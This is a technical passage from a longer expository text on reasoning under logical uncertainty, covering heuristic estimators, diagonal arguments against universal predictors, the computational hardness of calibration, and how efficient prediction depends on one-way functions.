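Seeing the argument above would not make a logical inductor raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture, although it could learn to trust such arguments after they had predicted well many times. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument at once, without needing a set of solved questions to learn from. But someone has to supply the argument, and if nobody has noticed the formula for cubes, the estimator will keep assigning probability 1 to a false claim.

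### Conditions that no known estimator meets

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that behaves like an expected value and takes proofs into account. For all quantities X and Y, constants a, b and c, and sets of arguments Π, they require:

- G(c | Π) = c;
- G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π), which is linearity;
- for any proof that X ≥ 0, an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π, which is respect for proofs.

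Repeating or reordering arguments, or adding irrelevant ones, should also not change the estimate, and the estimator should presume independence. The conditions about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all of these conditions.

Linearity and respect for proofs are already hard to combine. One simple estimator returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper bounds. It respects proofs but is not linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing else about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2, although the products provably add up to 1.

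Another method, cumulant propagation, fails in the opposite way. It works through a calculation step by step, keeps track of selected correlations and treats the rest as zero. It meets the other conditions but doesn't respect proofs. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose we know that X and Y have a correlation of 0.9, as do Y and Z. If we have no figure for X and Z and put it at 0, the estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

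6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

A square can't be negative, so the estimate of −1.2 is impossible. Setting the missing correlation to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 gives 0.42 instead, which is possible. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably the right default, but they don't know how to extend it efficiently to relations among many variables. Replacing −1.2 with 0 would be consistent with the proof, but it would discard the information in the estimate and break linearity.

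Chapter 9 of Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), continues this work by studying linearity and respect for proofs in boolean circuits. A boolean circuit combines input bits through gates such as "and" and "or" into one output bit, and the task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are coin flips. The simplest method treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In an example from the 2022 paper, two "and" gates share an input and feed into a final gate that outputs 1 when they differ. The simple method gives 30/64, or 47%, but the correct figure is 25%. An argument based on the shared input should correct this estimate.

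The circuit setting also shows why the estimator has to be given its proofs. If an efficient estimator could, without help, assign exactly 0 to circuits that never output 1 and a positive number to all others, it would solve a problem that complexity theorists believe has no efficient solution. Respect for proofs is a much weaker requirement, since it applies only after a proof has been supplied.

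### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues added a further principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we expected a new argument to raise our estimate, we should raise it already. For every quantity Y and every pair of sets Π′ ⊆ Π, they require

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

and call this iterated estimation. In the example with square roots, the estimate after one digit is 90.5. Asked at that point what its estimate will be after two digits, the estimator should also return 90.5, even though the second digit will in fact lower it to 90.

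A related condition, error orthogonality, also rules out predicting an error from another estimate. For all X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

This has the same form as Kosoy's orthogonality test, except that the estimator estimates its own errors, whereas Kosoy averages over a distribution of questions. Π₂ must lie within Π because later information may well reveal an error. Let X be the first digit, let Π and Π₁ be empty, and let Π₂ contain the proof that the digit is 5. The estimate for Y rose from 90 to 90.5, so the error is 0.5. Multiplying this error by the earlier estimate for X, 4.5, gives 2.25.

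A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about its own later estimates and returning its current estimate, which would make it no better at anything else. Both conditions also do little to constrain estimates for simple questions, because even the simplest equation they yield contains the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version without self-reference. Take a distribution over quantities Y and a predictor X, which is some number we can compute from the description of Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

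E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

which applies Kosoy's test to one chosen predictor instead of to every efficient function. They also want f to be self-accurate, which means accurate with respect to its own estimates. Given several predictors, linear regression finds a combination that is accurate with respect to all of them and to itself. The remaining question is whether we can compute that combination efficiently.

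Their first test case is the average product of n normally distributed variables with mean 0. For four variables, it is

C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

where C₁₂ is the covariance of the first two, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are 654,729,075 terms, so a natural heuristic estimate adds up only some of them. Suppose we have two such estimates, each with 100 terms. If the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the best weights depend only on how many terms the estimates share. With no overlap, each gets a weight of 1, and with 50 terms in common, each gets 2/3.

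A short formula can describe a very large set of terms, and Christiano and colleagues prove that computing the overlap of two such sets is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In the proof, the terms in one set correspond to assignments of truth values, the terms in the other correspond to ways of making every clause of the logical formula true, and the overlap corresponds to solutions. This rules out an efficient general method for finding the regression weights, unless such solutions can be counted efficiently. They conjecture that no other efficient method gives an exactly accurate combination either.

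We can sometimes compute an approximate combination by drawing random terms from one set and counting how many belong to the other. Christiano and colleagues prove that this gives an approximately accurate estimator, but its running time grows as the estimates come closer to duplicating each other. The running time can become exponential when two huge sets differ by a single term.

The second test case is the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. One estimate is half the product of the row sums, another is half the product of the column sums, and a cruder one is an eighth of the square of the sum of all entries. The table compares two ways of combining these three estimates. Regression uses the weights that are best for entries drawn from a standard normal distribution.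 The other multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the crude one, following a rule that the 2022 paper derived from the presumption of independence for a similar problem.

| Rows of the matrix | Permanent | Row estimate | Column estimate | Crude estimate | Regression | Multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 10 | 10.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| (20, 1), (1, 1) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 66.1 | −23.6 | 6.7 |

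Regression gives a negative estimate for a matrix whose entries are all positive, although the permanent of such a matrix is always positive. The multiplicative estimate in the second row is poor but is a possible value. But Christiano and colleagues found that the natural multiplicative combination isn't accurate in their sense. After both cases, they judged accuracy unlikely to be the right way to express that errors are unpredictable, and they left open what the right way would be.

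### Which arguments should count?

A proof verifier has exact rules for rejecting bad proofs, and a heuristic estimator needs similar rules for rejecting bad heuristic arguments. Otherwise, the presumption of independence can support almost any conclusion, because we can choose freely what to presume. For example, someone could pick an odd property of the primes that favors the conclusion they want, prove that property, and then reach the conclusion by treating the primes as otherwise random.

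Christiano and colleagues reply with a test instead of a definition. For any informal argument that mathematicians find convincing, such as the one for the number of twin primes, there should be a formal version that leads the estimator to the accepted value, and no further arguments, however misleading, should move the estimate far from it. An estimator could pass by storing the accepted values, so they propose to judge it on examples kept secret from its designers. Examples should be plentiful. After sampling from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments without a formal standard.

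Some true claims may have no good argument. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, but an explanation came only decades later. The squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so if primes and their powers together are evenly balanced, more primes must leave a remainder of 3. Christiano and colleagues expect most such regularities to have an explanation of this kind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Neither claim has a proof. The consistency of strong axiom systems may be an exception, because a random list of axioms would almost certainly lead to a contradiction.

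Selective presentation is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a total has 100 terms, 50 of them +1 and 50 of them −1. An advocate who computes only the positive terms moves the estimate from 0 to 50, and every argument is valid. A listener who knew that the advocate was showing all the positive terms and only those would conclude that the other 50 were negative, and would return to 0. The estimator can't do this, because it receives the arguments but no information about how the advocate chose them.

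Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues consider an infinite sum whose xth term is f(x)/x^(2/3), where f(x) looks random and is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The sum is almost certainly finite. Two debaters take turns, one revealing terms where f(x) is 2 and the other revealing terms where it is −1. Although the 2s are rarer, they are large enough that the first debater's kth term outweighs the second's by about a quarter. These differences add up without limit, so the estimate rises to infinity. Even proven upper and lower bounds on the quantity don't guarantee that the estimate converges.

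Christiano and colleagues answer that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has chosen the arguments to mislead, and that the known failures all involve badly behaved quantities such as these sums. They concede that if the same failures occurred with ordinary quantities, no estimator could pass their test, and the project of formalising heuristic arguments would be in doubt.

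## Why can no efficient predictor do well on every sequence of questions?

Someone who chooses the questions can defeat any predictor, much as an advocate who chooses the arguments can mislead a heuristic estimator. This is possible because the predictor's own output is a fact about a computation, so the questions can be about that output. The idea goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, recounts that Putnam took Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic to aim at a universal learning machine, and gave a diagonal proof that no such machine can exist.

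### The diagonal argument

Let P be a deterministic predictor. In round n, P receives the answers to the earlier questions and outputs a probability pₙ that the answer to question n is "yes". Question n is "Is pₙ below 1/2?"

If pₙ is below 1/2, the squared error is (1 − pₙ)², which is more than 0.25. Otherwise it is pₙ², which is at least 0.25. P's Brier score is therefore never better than 0.25, the score for answering 1/2 every time.

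For example, suppose P estimates the frequency of "yes" using Laplace's rule, which divides the number of past "yes" answers plus 1 by the number of rounds so far plus 2.

| Round | P's probability of "yes" | Answer | P's squared error | Error of always saying 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | yes | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2/4 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/5 | yes | 0.36 | 0.25 |
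| 5 | 3/6 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |

P's average error is 0.31. The answers alternate, and we could improve P to predict this pattern, but the improved predictor would get a different sequence of answers. For any P, a rival program can run P and answer "yes" if P's probability of "yes" is below 1/2, and "no" otherwise. The rival makes no mistakes and takes only slightly longer than P.

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives the same argument for programs that guess "yes" or "no". He adds that the program that generates the sequence is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

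### Predictors that toss coins

Suppose P tosses coins before it gives a probability, and the answer cannot depend on how they land. We can make the answer "yes" exactly when P's average forecast, taken over the coin tosses, is below 1/2. The expected squared error of a random forecast equals the squared error of its average plus its variance, so P's expected loss is still at least 0.25 per round.

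Coin tosses do make the rival's task harder, because if P tosses r coins, finding the exact average of its predictions may take 2^r runs. But 300 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 1/8 with a probability above 99.9%. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) shows that this margin is enough for a diagonal argument. Suppose the answer is "yes" when the estimated probability of "yes" is at most 1/2, and "no" otherwise. If the estimate is within 1/8, P gives the correct answer an average probability of at most 5/8, so the squared error is at least (3/8)², or about 0.14. More runs can bring this bound as close to 0.25 as we like. A rival that reuses the same samples gets the same estimates, so it can predict every answer.

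### An easy sequence beyond every time limit

If P takes n³ steps in round n, its rival takes a little more than n³ steps and is still a polynomial-time predictor. The same is true for every other fixed power of n. So for every polynomial-time predictor, there is a sequence on which another polynomial-time predictor does much better.

Optimal estimators still exist for some problems. Kosoy fixes the distribution of questions before looking for an estimator, whereas the diagonal argument fixes the predictor and then chooses the questions. Logical inductors avoid the difficulty by running longer than the traders they are built to resist.

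Dropping the time limit does not help either, as long as the predictor is a program. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses Ray Solomonoff's method of mixing all computable probability distributions over sequences. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence, but no program can compute those predictions. A program can compute approximations that improve with time, but someone must decide when each one is good enough. If a program decides, the result is a computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence.

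### Combining a fixed list of predictors

Although no efficient predictor can match every other efficient predictor, one can match every predictor on a fixed list by mixing their predictions. The mixture starts by giving each of the N predictors a weight of 1/N. In every round, its probability is the weighted average of theirs. Once the answer is known, it multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−s/2), where s is that predictor's squared error in the round.

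Let M be the mixture's total squared error after any number of rounds and B the total of the best predictor on the list. The difference M − B is the mixture's regret, and it satisfies

M − B ≤ 2 ln N

The proof uses the sum of all the weights, which starts at 1. The function e^(−x²/2) is concave for x between −1 and 1, so the weighted average of the predictors' factors is at most the factor that the average forecast would receive. Each round therefore multiplies the sum by at most e^(−m/2), where m is the mixture's squared error in that round, and the final sum is at most e^(−M/2). The best predictor's final weight, e^(−B/2)/N, can't exceed this sum, so taking logarithms gives M ≤ B + 2 ln N.

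For 1,000 predictors, the regret is at most 13.8. Over 10,000 rounds, the mixture's Brier score is at most 0.0014 above the best predictor's, even if an opponent who knows the whole method chooses the answers.

The mixture has to run every predictor on the list, so its running time is the sum of theirs, plus a few steps per predictor to update the weights. If it combines a thousand predictors that take n² steps each, it takes about 1,000 × n² steps.

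The mixture has a diagonal sequence too. Over T rounds of this sequence, M is at least 0.25 × T, so by the regret bound every predictor on the list has a total error of at least 0.25 × T − 13.8. We can add the program that predicts this sequence as member 1,001, but the enlarged mixture will have a new diagonal sequence. If we kept adding predictors so that the list eventually included every polynomial-time predictor, the mixture's running time would outgrow every polynomial.

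Legg describes a single predictor that works on every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. It runs all such programs side by side and follows one whose output agrees with the answers so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general method can recognise them all, so the predictor has to store the number that never stop, which takes about n bits. A predictor with the same range can't be much shorter, because a short program can generate a short predictor's diagonal sequence. Predictors that cover many sequences must therefore be long, even if they have unlimited computing time.

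### How rare is success?

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, compares the sequences that a method can learn with those that it can't. The method sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one bit at a time and guesses each bit before seeing it. Suppose the method learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. The method's guesses then determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it can learn is fixed by the finite beginning before that point. There are countably many finite beginnings but uncountably many sequences, so the method fails to learn nearly all of them.

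A more lenient standard requires only that the share of wrong guesses tends to 0. A method that always guesses 1 then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, since the bits in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be anything if all the others are 1. Belot proves that the set of successes is still meagre, a topological term for very sparse.

In a game that illustrates this, two players build a sequence by taking turns adding a finite string of any length. On each turn, the second player adds bits that the method predicts incorrectly, until at least half of all its predictions so far are wrong. The share of wrong predictions then can't tend to 0, whatever the first player does. If the method is computable, a program can play for the second player. Belot uses this to show that the sequences on which the method succeeds are also rare among the computable sequences, in a version of meagreness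 adapted to them.

There is no best method either. Reversing every guess gives a method that succeeds only where the original fails. For any method and any sequence it can't learn, another method learns that sequence and every sequence the original learns. Under the strict standard, this new method can switch between the original and a method built for the added sequence each time it makes a mistake. On any of these sequences, one of the two eventually stops making mistakes, so the new method does too.

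We can infer little from these results about how often a method will fail in practice, because a meagre set can have a high probability. The sequences in which the share of 1s tends to one half also form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. In the comparison, Belot deliberately avoids assuming that some sequences are more likely than others, but a reasoner facing ordinary questions may have good reason to assume this.

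### Calibration against an opponent

Calibration is a weaker requirement than accuracy, but no deterministic forecaster can guarantee it on every sequence. In the diagonal sequence, a claim is true exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 1/2, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

Randomness can greatly improve calibration, although it didn't improve the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster says either 49% or 51% each day, and says 49% with probability 50.5% on odd days and 49.5% on even days. The average forecast is just below 50% on odd days and just above it on even days, so the diagonal rule makes the answer "yes" on odd days and "no" on even days. Of the claims given 49%, 50.5% are then true, and of those given 51%, 49.5% are true. Both forecasts are off by only 1.5 percentage points. If the forecaster always said 49% on odd days and 51% on even days,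 both would be off by 51 points.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on every sequence, without knowing anything about how the answers arise. Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 to every test that halts and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would likely pass. According to Drucker's *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2011), Lance Fortnow and Vohra later gave evidence that a forecaster without such knowledge can't always pass in polynomial time, even when the test runs in polynomial time.

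### Why precise calibration is hard to compute

The number of days needed for calibration depends on the number of possible outcomes, d, and the permitted error, ε. Each forecast is a list of d probabilities. The older algorithms choose forecasts from a grid of such lists and need enough days to check those on the grid. This takes roughly (1/ε)^d days, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so doubling the number of outcomes squares the time.

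Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, study weak calibration, a smoother requirement that deterministic algorithms can meet. A forecast between two grid points counts partly towards each. If the grid points are 40% and 50%, a forecast of 43% counts 70% towards the 40% point and 30% towards the 50% point. A small change in the forecast therefore never moves it abruptly from one group to another.

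They show that a fast algorithm for precise weak calibration could find approximate Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in an approximate one, neither can gain much. The reduction works as follows:

1. The algorithm forecasts which pair of moves the two players will choose.
2. Each player responds to the forecast of the other's move with a nearly best strategy, smoothed so that similar forecasts lead to similar responses.
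3. The program draws a pair of moves from these strategies and reports it to the algorithm as the day's outcome.
4. After many days, the program picks a random day and a grid point near that day's forecast, and returns the players' responses to it.

Calibration means that on days when the forecast is close to a given grid point, the outcomes match that point on average. Those outcomes come from the players' responses to nearly that forecast. So the forecast must be close to the pair of responses it produces, which makes those responses an approximate equilibrium.

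In a two-player game where each player has d moves, neither player can gain more than 4F + 22 × d × ε^(1/3) by deviating, where F is the calibration error. The argument therefore requires high precision. With ten moves per player, reducing the last term to 0.1 requires an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Hazan and Kakade conclude that no algorithm achieves a calibration error of ε^c, for any fixed c > 0, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomised algorithm. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, and most complexity theorists believe some of them have no efficient randomised algorithm.

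### What a fixed precision allows

*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives a randomised forecaster that needs only about d^(1/ε²) days, up to constant and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For any fixed ε, this is polynomial in d, the number of outcomes.

The forecaster combines about log(d)/ε² simpler forecasters and follows one of them at random each day. Each predicts the frequencies it has seen in a recent window, and the windows have very different lengths. Such a forecast is poor only if the outcomes keep changing from one part of the window to the next. Each part then has lower entropy than the whole, meaning that its outcomes are less varied. Entropy is between 0 and log d, so it can't keep falling, and the forecasts therefore can't be poor at many window lengths.

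This is consistent with Hazan and Kakade's result, which concerns deterministic algorithms and an error that shrinks as d grows. Peng's forecaster is randomised and works with a fixed error. Peng also proves, without any unproven assumption, that every forecaster needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds to reach error ε. If ε is 1/d, this is about d^(log d), which grows faster than any polynomial, so even randomised forecasters cannot achieve that precision in polynomial time.

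"Polynomial" also makes the construction sound more practical than it is. With 1,000 outcomes and ε = 0.1, Peng's construction uses 691 simpler forecasters and about 10^2,779 days to guarantee an average error of at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2.

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduces the number of days to d^(O(1/ε)). Its method works equally well for d separate yes-or-no questions each day, such as whether it will rain in each of d cities. All earlier bounds for that problem were exponential in d. Room for further improvement is limited, since *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) notes that, with enough outcomes, the number of days must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε.

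### Measuring how far a predictor is from calibration

The forecaster who said 49% before every "yes" and 51% before every "no" had an error of 51 points, but changing every forecast to 50% would make the forecaster perfectly calibrated. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the forecasts that produces perfect calibration, which in this example is one percentage point.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) shows that this distance can be hard to compute even with a full table of the questions, their frequencies, the right answers and the forecasts. A perfectly calibrated predictor divides the questions into groups and forecasts the frequency of "yes" within each group. Finding the nearest such predictor means finding the best division, and the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of questions. If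 all questions are equally common and every answer is certain, an algorithm can find the distance for n questions in about n⁴ steps. If either condition fails, computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Each logical question has a definite answer, so the difficulty comes from some questions being more common than others. An approximate answer is easier to compute. Qiao gives an algorithm with an error of at most ε that runs in (n/ε)^(O(1/ε)) steps, which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε.

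### When someone else chooses the question

Optimal estimators, calibrated forecasters and mixtures all have guarantees about averages, but a good average can include serious mistakes. Suppose an estimator is perfect on the 9 million seven-digit numbers, except that it gives 900 composite numbers a 100% chance of being prime. These mistakes add only 0.0001 to its Brier score. But someone who knew the 900 numbers could offer bets on those alone, and a bettor who trusted the estimator would lose every time.

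The average still gives some protection if the friend isn't too selective. If no number comes up more than 100 times as often as the bettor assumed, the average squared error is at most 100 times as large, or 0.01 in this example. The bound is useless if the friend can pick a single number.

Every estimator P must do badly on some questions. For each size k, one can write the question "Does P give this question a probability below 1/2?" P's squared error on it is at least 0.25. If the question appears with probability only 2^(−k), that error has a negligible effect on P's average error, so P can still be optimal despite failing on one such question of every size.

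### Choosing when to answer

A predictor can do much better if it can choose which question to answer. Drucker studies a problem in which a frog wants to cross a road once without being hit. The frog can watch the traffic for as long as it likes, but it can't see whether a car is coming in the next minute. An opponent who knows the frog's strategy, but not its coin tosses, decides when the cars come.

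Suppose at most one car will ever pass. If the frog has a fixed rule for when to cross, the opponent can send the car at that moment. If the frog instead picks one of the first 100 minutes at random, its chance of being hit is at most 1%.

Drucker's main theorem needs only the much weaker assumption that the share of minutes with a car, counted from the start, keeps returning to ε or arbitrarily close to it. The frog can then cross safely with a probability as close to 1 − ε as desired. Roughly, it is more likely to cross when fewer cars have passed recently. No strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ε, since cars might come independently with probability about ε each minute. If the assumption is false, the frog might wait forever, but its chance of being hit is still at most slightly above ε.

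The same holds for a list of claims of which only 1% are true in the long run. A reasoner who may choose one claim to call false can have a nearly 99% chance of being right, even if an opponent who knew the reasoner's method wrote the list. The bettor with the licence plate can't choose, because the friend decides which number to bet on.

Drucker also proves a result that needs no assumption about the sequence. A forecaster chooses when to make a single forecast, which is that a share p of the next N bits will be 1s, and also chooses N and p. For any ε > 0, some randomised strategy gives a forecast within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − ε.

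To do this, the forecaster divides 2^m bits into halves, quarters and so on, down to single bits. It picks one of the m rounds of halving at random, then a random block from those split in that round. It watches the block's first half and predicts the same share of 1s for the second. Splitting a block raises the average squared share of 1s by a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' shares. Averaged over the blocks in each round, these increases add up to at most 1/4 over all m rounds, so the expected squared difference for the forecaster's block is at most 1/m. With m = 1,000, the two shares differ by more than 0.1 at most 10% of the time, but the forecaster may have to watch nearly 2^1,000 bits, or about 10^301, before making its single prediction.

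## How do the limits depend on one-way functions?

The diagonal argument builds a separate sequence for each predictor, and a slightly slower program can predict that sequence without error. If one-way functions exist, the limit is stronger, because a single fast program can turn random seeds into sequences that no polynomial-time predictor can predict, however large the polynomial.

### A short seed and a long sequence

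A pseudorandom generator expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. The hidden bit from Kosoy's example is enough to build one. Let g be a one-way permutation of the strings of k bits, let y be a random string that everyone can see, and let b(x) be the inner product of x and y. The generator works as follows:

1. It takes a random seed x₀ of k bits.
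2. It applies g repeatedly to get x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁) and so on up to xₘ₋₁.
3. It outputs b(xₘ₋₁), b(xₘ₋₂), …, b(x₀), in that order.

Suppose a predictor has seen every bit down to b(xᵢ) and has to forecast b(xᵢ₋₁). We can even give it xᵢ. From xᵢ it can compute xᵢ₊₁, xᵢ₊₂ and so on, and therefore all the bits it has already seen, so those bits don't help any further. Since xᵢ is g(xᵢ₋₁), the predictor has to forecast b(xᵢ₋₁) from g(xᵢ₋₁) and y, which is the hidden-bit problem. So no efficient predictor can noticeably improve on an estimate of 1/2 for any bit in the sequence.

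Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator with this property passes every other efficient test. Later work showed how to build a generator from any one-way function, not only a permutation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reviews the standard transformations between generators and one-way functions, which show that either both exist or neither does.

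With unlimited time, prediction would be easy. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. A predictor could list all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, cross out those that disagree with the bits so far, and guess the next bit that most of the remaining seeds produce. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so it would make at most 256 mistakes. An efficient predictor would make about half a million.

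### Missing data and missing computation

Before the generator outputs its first bit, the forecaster lacks information about the seed, because nothing they have seen depends on it. Each new bit rules out about half of the remaining seeds. After 300 bits, the expected number of wrong seeds that still fit is about 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁴. The data then almost certainly determine the seed and every later bit, so the forecaster's remaining uncertainty is logical.

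Predicting a generator with a secret seed is different from predicting a remote digit of π, where the program and its input are public. If someone published the seed, anyone could run the generator and predict its output perfectly. One-way functions therefore don't make any particular public computation hard to predict. When a public computation is hard to predict, it is because it takes a long time to run, and diagonal arguments can prove that some public computations are hard without assuming that one-way functions exist.

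| Question | Do the forecaster's data settle it? | Who can know the answer in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| First bit of the generator | No | Whoever has the seed |
| Bit 301 of the generator | Almost certainly | Whoever has the seed |
| The hidden bit, given g(x) and y | Yes | Whoever chose x |
| First digit of 3↑ⁿ3 for large n | Yes | Probably nobody |

The last column matters because one-way functions exist exactly when some fast method generates hard NP questions along with their solutions. Liu and Pass (2020) attribute this observation to Russell Impagliazzo in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

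### Continuing the output of any sampler

In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin studied a prediction task called universal extrapolation. A sampler is a polynomial-time program that uses random bits to produce a string. The task is to take a sampler and the beginning of its output, then draw each possible continuation with nearly the same probability that the sampler would produce it after that beginning. Impagliazzo and Levin stated that efficient algorithms can do this for every sampler exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

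One direction follows from the generator. Its first few hundred bits almost certainly determine the seed, so the true probability that the next bit is a 1 is either 0 or 1. An extrapolator that came within 10 percentage points of this probability would guess the next bit correctly at least 90% of the time. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can do that.

Conversely, suppose there are no one-way functions. Consider the function that takes a sampler's random bits and a number i and returns the first i bits of the sampler's output. An efficient algorithm can invert this function, that is, find random bits that would have produced the observed beginning. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sampling in reverse. Running the sampler on those bits then gives a continuation.

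The inverter has to choose with equal probability among all the strings of random bits that fit the observed output. Suppose a sampler tosses a coin and prints 010101… if it lands heads, or independent random bits if it lands tails, and the output so far is 0101. Heads always produces this beginning and tails produces it one time in sixteen, so the probability of heads is now 16/17, and the next bit is 0 with probability 33/34, or about 97%. An inverter that always returned random bits from the tails case would give 50% instead. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Impagliazzo and Luby which shows that if efficient algorithms can invert every efficiently computable function, they can also choose among the possible inputs with nearly equal probability.

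Extrapolation produces a sample, whereas the predictors discussed so far output a probability. We can estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 by running the extrapolator 1,000 times and counting how often that bit is 1. This estimate is almost always accurate to within 5 percentage points.

The same method applies to Kosoy's samplable problems, where a fast program generates questions with answers. We can treat the question as the beginning of the program's output and the answer as its continuation. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient algorithm could therefore answer nearly all such yes-or-no questions correctly whenever the generator's answers are reliable. For these problems, 1/2 can be the best available estimate only if one-way functions exist.

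If one-way functions do exist, universal efficient prediction is impossible, in the sense that no efficient algorithm comes close to the true conditional probabilities of every efficient source. A forecaster can still say something useful about such a source. On the generator's output, a constant forecast of 1/2 is 50 percentage points away from the true conditional probability of almost every bit, but it is nearly calibrated, and no efficient rival has a noticeably lower Brier score. The forecast therefore fails the standard of universal extrapolation, which compares it with the source, but does well under Kosoy's definition, which compares it with other efficient forecasts.

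### Predicting a source without knowing its program

An extrapolator in this sense is given the sampler's program, whereas Solomonoff wanted to predict a sequence without knowing what had produced it. His method uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. It gives a continuation a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the whole sequence with that continuation added. Continuations that keep the sequence simple therefore get most of the weight. No program can compute K, and in 1964 Solomonoff suggested limiting the running time of the programs.

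The time-bounded version replaces all possible sources with a single sampler. Feed t random bits to a universal machine, which can run any program, and stop it after t steps. The resulting distribution over outputs is the time-bounded universal distribution, Qᵗ. A program of d bits appears at the start of the random input with probability 2^(−d). If that program runs within the time limit and gives the string x probability D(x), then, up to constants,

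Qᵗ(x) ≥ 2^(−d) × D(x)

This plays the same role as the starting weight of 1/N in a mixture of N predictors. The logarithm of D(x)/Qᵗ(x) is at most d. The relative entropy between the source and Qᵗ is the average of this logarithm, so it is at most d bits for the whole sequence. Relative entropy adds up over the symbols, so with m symbols the average per symbol is at most d/m bits. If the relative entropy for some symbol is v bits, the two predictions for that symbol differ by at most √(0.35v).

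For a source with a 1,000-bit program, we might want predictions within 10 percentage points for 90% of the symbols. This requires v to be at most 0.029 on those symbols, which an average of 0.0029 over all symbols guarantees. A sequence of about 350,000 symbols is long enough to bring the average down to that level.

The argument shows that Qᵗ predicts well, but its predictions may still be hard to compute. If universal extrapolation is possible, it applies to Qᵗ, which is itself an efficient sampler. An algorithm that extrapolates Qᵗ can then predict every source whose program is short enough.

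### Learning in a world without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin did not state this idea precisely or prove it. Hirahara and Nanashima did both in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023). Pessiland is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which typical NP problems are hard but one-way functions don't exist, so it has neither fast general problem-solvers nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima point out that learning would be easy there, and suggest "Learnabilica" as an alternative name.

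The main difficulty is that an inverter for Qᵗ may fail on rare outputs. If a source has a 20-bit program, an output that is rare under Qᵗ can be about a million times as likely under the source. The inverter's failures must be correspondingly rarer, which takes more time. For a source with a long program, the running time would be enormous.

A better measure than the program's length is computational depth. The depth of a string x is

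−log Qᵗ(x) − K(x)

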